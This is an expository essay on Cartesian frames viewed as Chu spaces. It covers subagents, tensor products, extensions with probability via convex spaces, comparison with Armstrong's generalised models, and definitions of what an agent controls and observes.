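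The same functor gives another definition of a subagent, in which C ◁ D exactly when C ≃ D°(Z) for some frame Z over the options of D. For the driver, Z has two options, "seaside" and "highway", and a single environment, and its entries are those two roads. For a member of a team, the environments of Z are the other members' choices.

To see that this definition agrees with the one through ⊥, suppose first that C ◁ D. Let Z have the options of C, with the morphisms from C to D as its environments and g(a) as the entry at a and (g, h). The entry of D°(Z) at a and ((g, h), f) is then

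g(a)·f = a·h(f),

so each column of D°(Z) is the column of C at h(f). Since C ◁ D, every environment of C is of the form h(f), and the two frames differ only by repeated columns.

Conversely, each environment y of Z gives a morphism from D°(Z) to D, which sends x to x·y and pulls f back to (y, f). Together these morphisms cover all the environments of D°(Z), so D°(Z) ◁ D. If C is equivalent to D°(Z), then C ◁ D. We can change the environment to which a morphism pulls f back, as long as the new one has an equal column, so repeated rows and columns don't affect the relation.

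In the staircase example, let D be the team's frame, and let Z be the frame whose options are Anna's settings, whose environments are Ben's settings, and whose entries are the pairs of settings. Then D°(Z) has Anna's two options and four environments, each of which combines a setting of Ben's switch with a way to wire the lamp. Its columns are 0 1 and 1 0, each appearing twice, so it collapses to Anna's original frame, and Anna is a subagent of the team.

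But the team's frame also collapses to the swap matrix, so the team is in turn a subagent of Anna. The relation compares what agents can bring about and does not record which of them contains the other.

An agent is not always a subagent of a team formed by the tensor product. If C and D have incompatible entries w and v, then C ⊗ D has no environments, so C's single environment cannot come from an environment of C ⊗ D.

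### Standard facts and new definitions

Garrabrant says that the second and third posts of the sequence mostly present standard facts about Chu spaces. They cover morphisms, duality, sums, products and equivalence, and he adds an interpretation in terms of agency. He refers readers to nLab and to Pratt's guide to the literature for more on the mathematics. The formulas for ⊗, ⅋ and ⊸ in a later post are not new either. They are instances of Chu's theorem, and Pratt's 1999 notes *Chu Spaces* include a chapter on the operations of linear logic and process algebra over Chu spaces.

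Garrabrant and his coauthors likewise prove in an appendix that frames over W form a category with an initial and a terminal object, and that this category is isomorphic to its opposite. In a footnote there, they cite Barr's 1979 monograph for the systematic study of star-autonomous categories. In the main text, they call being able to define morphisms between frames one of the framework's novel strengths. This is fair for decision theory, where people usually study one matrix at a time, but the definition of these morphisms dates from the 1970s.

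They also call the modelling of subagents a novel contribution, and this claim covers the mathematics as well as the interpretation. The relation uses only standard ingredients, namely composition and the correspondence between environments and morphisms to ⊥. The new step is to require every one of these morphisms to factor through D, and to read the result as a relation between agents.

Garrabrant's first post also defines what an agent can control and what it can observe. These definitions use the rows and columns of a single matrix and no morphisms.

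## What Cartesian frames leave out and what they add

Chu's theorem can start from any closed category with pullbacks, but Cartesian frames always start from sets. An agent's options therefore have no order or topology, and the agent cannot mix two options by tossing a coin. The same holds for environments. For decision theory, the lack of mixtures is the most serious loss, and Garrabrant and colleagues name probability as a topic for future work.

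### Adding chance

We can recover part of the loss without leaving sets by using probability distributions over worlds as the entries, and counting every mixture of options as an option and every mixture of environments as an environment. Morphisms between frames without repeated rows then preserve mixtures automatically, for the same reason that the embedding of vector spaces is full. But the tensor product still has too few options. Each option is a pair of mixtures, one from each agent, so Anna and Ben on the staircase can each toss their own coin, but they cannot both follow the same coin.

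Starting from the category of convex spaces fixes this. A convex space is a set with a rule for forming weighted averages of its elements, and its maps are the functions that preserve averages. The maps from one convex space to another also form a convex space, and a map out of X ⊗ Y is a function of x and y that preserves averages in each. The category has pullbacks, so Chu's theorem applies. We assume W is finite and use the distributions over W as the value object. A frame with finite sets of options A and environments E then becomes the distributions on A paired with the distributions on E. Its entry at p and q is the distribution over W that results from drawing an option from p and an environment from q independently.

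The tensor product of the distributions on A and the distributions on B consists of all distributions on A × B, because a function that preserves averages in each argument is determined by its values at the pairs (a, b), and those values can be anything. The team's options therefore include following a shared coin.

Chance also changes which environments a team can have. Suppose that Ben has a dial with three positions instead of a switch, and that his lamp is on either at exactly one position or at all three:

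| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **position 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **position 2** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **position 3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anna's frame is still the swap matrix, so flipping her switch always changes the lamp. If the lamp is on at an odd number of dial positions when her switch is down, it is on at an even number when her switch is up. Ben's frame has no column with the lamp on at an even number of positions, so the team has no environment and the tensor product collapses to ⊤.

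With mixtures, the team has an environment in which the lamp is on with probability ½ for all six combinations of switch and dial. Anna's half of it is an equal mixture of her two columns, and Ben's is an equal mixture of his four. This environment is not a mixture of fixed wirings, because there are none. Whether it should count as an environment depends on interpretation. Frames over sets require a single circuit that accounts for every outcome, while the mixed version only requires the probabilities to match.

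*A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) is about physics, but it comes close to a theory of frames with chance because the processes it starts from can have random outcomes.

### Armstrong's generalised models

Stuart Armstrong added probability in another way, by translating frames into his own formalism of generalised models. In a generalised model, a list of features describes the possible situations and a function Q assigns probabilities to them. The situations in a frame's generalised model are triples (a, e, w) of an option, an environment and a world. Armstrong requires Q(a, e, w) to be positive when a·e = w and zero otherwise, so the option and environment determine the world. Many choices of Q meet this requirement for the same frame. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a relation that links (a, h(f), w) to (g(a), f, w).

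These models form a category, and forgetting Q gives a functor from it to the category of frames. Armstrong argues that every morphism of frames comes from a relation that respects the probabilities. Given Q for C, he assigns a probability to each option b, environment f and world w of D. He adds up the probabilities of (a, h(f), w) over all options a that g sends to b, then divides the total equally among the environments of D that h sends to h(f).

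This formula meets his own requirements only if g and h are both onto. For example, the driver's morphism from two roads to three gives the country road probability zero, but every option must have a positive probability in every environment. The umbrella frame's first morphism to ⊥ uses only the rainy column, so the formula leaves the probability of sun unassigned. These are the morphisms that make the driver and the umbrella carrier subagents. The comparison works for the frames, but its account of morphisms leaves out the cases that the theory of subagents needs most.

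Q assigns probabilities to an agent's own options, whereas Garrabrant and his coauthors start from an agent who can choose freely. The version with convex spaces lets the agent choose a mixture of options but does not predict which mixture it will choose.

### Merging rows when options can mix

Over sets, the tensor product of Cartesian frames respects biextensional equivalence, so nothing is lost by comparing frames up to that equivalence. The crossword argument for this relies on matrices, but another argument uses only homotopy. Each morphism (g, h) from C to D has a table whose entry at an option a of C and an environment f of D is g(a)·f = a·h(f). Two morphisms are homotopic exactly when they have the same table. Tensoring with a third frame G gives a morphism from C ⊗ G to D ⊗ G, whose entry at the option (a, x) and the environment (u, v) is a·h(v(x)). This is the entry of the original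 table at a and v(x), so homotopic morphisms stay homotopic after tensoring, and equivalent frames have equivalent tensor products.

This argument works in any closed category, but the connection between homotopy and merging rows does not hold in every one. The agent who sees the weather before deciding about the umbrella has four plans. With chance included, the mixtures of these plans form a tetrahedron. But the resulting worlds depend only on the probability of carrying the umbrella in rain and the probability of carrying it in sun, and these pairs form a square. For example, an equal mixture of "always" and "never" has the same row as an equal mixture of "only in rain" and "only in sun", since both make the two probabilities ½.

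Let P be the frame with the tetrahedron and P′ the one with the square. Merging equal rows in P gives P′, but the two are not homotopy equivalent. A morphism from P′ back to P would have to send the corners of the square to the four plans. The centre of the square is the midpoint of both diagonals, so it would have to go to two different mixtures.

Merging rows now affects the tensor product. The environments of P ⊗ P* are the morphisms from P to itself, which include the identity. The environments of P′ ⊗ P* are the morphisms from P′ to P. Each world includes the weather, so such a morphism must preserve it. That would require undoing the merging, which is impossible. P ⊗ P* therefore has an environment and P′ ⊗ P* has none, although P and P′ differ only by repeated rows.

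Anyone who adds chance to frames must therefore choose between homotopy equivalence and Barr's method. Homotopy equivalence respects the tensor product but distinguishes P from P′, which seem to describe the same abilities. Barr's method keeps only P′ and corrects the tensor products where necessary. Over sets this choice doesn't arise, because every onto function has a right inverse, so the merging can always be undone.

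### Theorems that frames do not use

Order and topology are smaller losses than mixtures, because the columns of a matrix over sets can encode them. The representation theorems that prove this play no part in the theory of frames, but they do bear on it. Suppose that we rank the worlds, and that option b dominates option a, meaning that a·e ≤ b·e for every environment e. Then for any morphism (g, h) we have

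g(a)·f = a·h(f) ≤ b·h(f) = g(b)·f,

so g(b) dominates g(a). Every morphism preserves dominance, whatever the ranking. The embedding of ordered sets gives a partial converse. If there are only two worlds, good and bad, and each frame has one environment for each upper set of its options, then every function that preserves dominance is half of a morphism. Without a theorem of this kind, an agent theorist can check whether a particular map is a morphism but has no independent description of which maps will pass.

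Pavlović's universal property would shorten some proofs. For example, Garrabrant checks directly that p°, which applies a function p from W to V to every entry of a frame, is a functor, but this also follows from the universal property. Let F be the functor that sends a frame over W to its set of options. Since F sends ⊥ to W, the universal property and p give a functor from frames over W to frames over V. This functor sends (A, E) to the pair of F(A, E), which is A, and F of its transpose, which is E. The entries are p(a·e), so the functor is p°. The same theorem shows that p° preserves the tensor product laxly.

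### Linear logic without reuse

Garrabrant and his coauthors omit ⊗ and ⊸ from the 2021 paper and mention linear logic only in the conclusion, among topics for future work. The earlier forum posts define both operations. Garrabrant writes there that he passes over the links with category theory because he has limited time and familiarity with the subject, not because he considers them unimportant.

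Both operations have a use in describing agents who make commitments. For a set S of worlds, let 1_S be the frame with one option and the members of S as its environments, where the entry at s is s itself. An environment of 1_S ⊗ C is a column of C whose entries all lie in S, and an option of 1_S ⊸ C is a row of C whose entries all lie in S. So 1_S ⊗ C is C under the assumption that the world will be in S, and 1_S ⊸ C is C after its agent commits to keeping the world in S. For the driver with three roads, let S be the outcomes 5, 6 and 7, in which she is not late. Assuming S removes the rainy column and committing to S removes the seaside road. The law

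Hom(1_S ⊗ C, D) ≅ Hom(C, 1_S ⊸ D)

then says that an assumption on the source of a morphism is worth the same as a commitment on its target.

Neither the posts nor the paper includes the operator "!", which marks an assumption as reusable. This matters when a single choice takes effect in two places. Suppose one lever moves both switches on the staircase together. The lamp is then always off or always on, depending on the wiring, so the columns are 00 and 11. Neither is a column of the swap matrix, so sending each setting a to the pair (a, a) is not part of a morphism from Anna's frame to the team's frame. Using the embedding i, we can define !C as the frame that has the options of C and, as its environments, all functions from options to worlds. For Anna this frame has all four columns, so copying the setting is then part of a morphism. Similarly, when a predictor also computes an agent's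 choice, that choice appears once in the predictor's computation and once in the agent's action.

### Frames built from frames

The functor D°, which turns a frame Z = (X, Y) over the options of D = (B, F) into a frame over worlds, is one of the theory's additions. Its definition does not depend on sets. In any closed category, a pairing x ⊗ y → b and a pairing b ⊗ f → ⊥ combine into

x ⊗ y ⊗ f → b ⊗ f → ⊥,

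so we get an object with points x and states y ⊗ f. This needs neither pullbacks nor internal homs, and it applies to convex spaces without change.

Unlike p°, D° treats the agent and the environment differently. It preserves products &, because ⊗ distributes over sums of states, but not sums ⊕ or duals. In the snack example, D has the options 2 and 3, and its two environments decide whether 2 means an orange or an apple. Let Z₀ and Z₁ each have one option and one environment, with entry 2. If we add them first and then apply D°, both rows are "orange, apple", so the agent's choice never affects the fruit. If we apply D° first and then add, there are four environments, and in two of them the fruit depends on the agent's choice. Pavlović's universal property does not supply D°, since it concerns functors that preserve duals.

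C is a subagent of D exactly when C ≃ D°(Z) for some Z. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* distinguishes two kinds of subagent. C is additive if we can choose Z with a single environment, as for the driver who does not use the country road. It is multiplicative if we can choose Z so that every option of D occurs as an entry of Z, as for Anna in the team with Ben. By the decomposition theorem of Garrabrant and his coauthors, C is a subagent of D exactly when it is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of D.

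For the proof, let B₀ be the set of entries of Z, and let M be D with only the options in B₀. M is an additive subagent of D, because it is D with fewer options. Regarded as a frame over B₀, Z has every option of M as an entry, and M°(Z) is the same frame as D°(Z), so C is a multiplicative subagent of M. The converse follows from transitivity.

An agent who always carries an umbrella and cannot control the weather has a frame with one row, UR US. It is a subagent of ⊥, whose agent picks any of the four worlds. M is an agent who has committed to carrying the umbrella but still picks between rain and sun. Handing the choice of weather to the environment turns M into the original agent. We can also hand over the weather first and then commit to the umbrella. This second order works in general if Z has at least one environment. We add a row to Z for every option b of D, with b in each column,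 so that every option of D occurs, and then remove these rows.

Transitivity uses only composition in the starting category, but the decomposition also needs images, because B₀ is the image of the function from X × Y to B. Describing M as a team whose members choose from X and Y also requires M to be equivalent to the frame with options X × Y. Over sets, this follows by choosing, for each element of B₀, a pair (x, y) that maps to it. The proofs that the various definitions of a subagent agree make similar choices of right inverses. For convex spaces such a choice may not exist, as in the example of the square and the tetrahedron. The decomposition still holds there as a statement about D°, but M can be described as a team only after merging rows.

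### What an agent can control and observe

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) restates Garrabrant's definitions of control and observation in terms of morphisms and products. An agent can ensure a set S of worlds if some row of its frame C lies entirely in S. Equivalently, there is a morphism from 1_S to C, since such a morphism picks an option a and sends each environment e to a·e, which must be in S. An agent can prevent S if it can ensure the complement of S, and it controls S if it can both ensure and prevent S.

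It follows that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. This is the precise sense in which D's agent is at least as strong. It also explains why the driver with two roads and the agent of P, the frame with the single entry 5, are equally strong, since both can ensure exactly the sets that contain 5.

An agent observes S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the result is in S and the same world as a₁ otherwise. For example, the agent with four umbrella plans observes whether it rains and controls whether it carries an umbrella. The agent with only the options "umbrella" and "no umbrella" controls the umbrella but does not observe the rain. The new form of the definition requires that C ≃ C₀ & C₁ for some frame C₀ with all its entries in S and some frame C₁ with all its entries outside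 S. An agent that observes S is thus like a pair of agents, one promised that the world will be in S and the other promised that it will not.

An agent can both control and observe the same set S only if its frame has no environments. Suppose the agent controls S, so it has an option r with all its entries in S and an option r′ with all its entries outside S. If the agent also observes S, it has an option a that agrees with r′ whenever the result is in S and with r otherwise. For any environment e, if a·e is in S, it equals r′·e, which is not in S. If a·e is not in S, it equals r·e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so there are no environments.

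It is easy to make mistakes about how the definitions interact with the frame operations. Garrabrant claimed that, for frames with options or environments, the agent of C ⊕ D controls a set exactly when the agent of C or the agent of D does. Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample over two worlds x and y. The rows of C are y x and x x, and those of D are x y and y y. C's agent can ensure x but not y, and D's agent can ensure y but not x, so neither controls anything. The agent of C ⊕ D can choose the row x x or the row y y, so it controls {x}. Garrabrant removed the claim and blamed the error on the danger of proofs marked "trivial".

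What an agent observes also depends on how much detail the worlds include. In an example from Garrabrant's sequence, an AI system receives a number and answers whether it is prime. The system stays cool if it always gives the same answer, but it gets hot if it computes an answer that depends on the number. If the worlds record the heat, the system does not observe whether the number is prime, because it has no option that matches the cool "prime" answer for primes and the cool "not prime" answer for other numbers. If we apply a function that removes the heat from the description, answering accurately becomes such an option, and the system observes primality. Applying such a function never destroys an observation, as long as the set being observed corresponds exactly to a set of the coarser worlds.

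The definitions that use morphisms and products extend better to probabilities than those that use rows. For convex spaces, S can be any convex set of distributions, such as those in which the agent carries an umbrella with probability at least 0.9. A morphism from 1_S to C then means that the agent can guarantee at least this probability. The row-by-row definition of observation fails because a 50 per cent chance of rain belongs neither to the rainy worlds nor to the sunny ones. The product definition avoids this problem, since the environments of the product of the rainy frame and the sunny frame include all mixtures of rain and sun. The options of this product are pairs of probabilities of carrying the umbrella, one for each kind of weather, and together they form a square.
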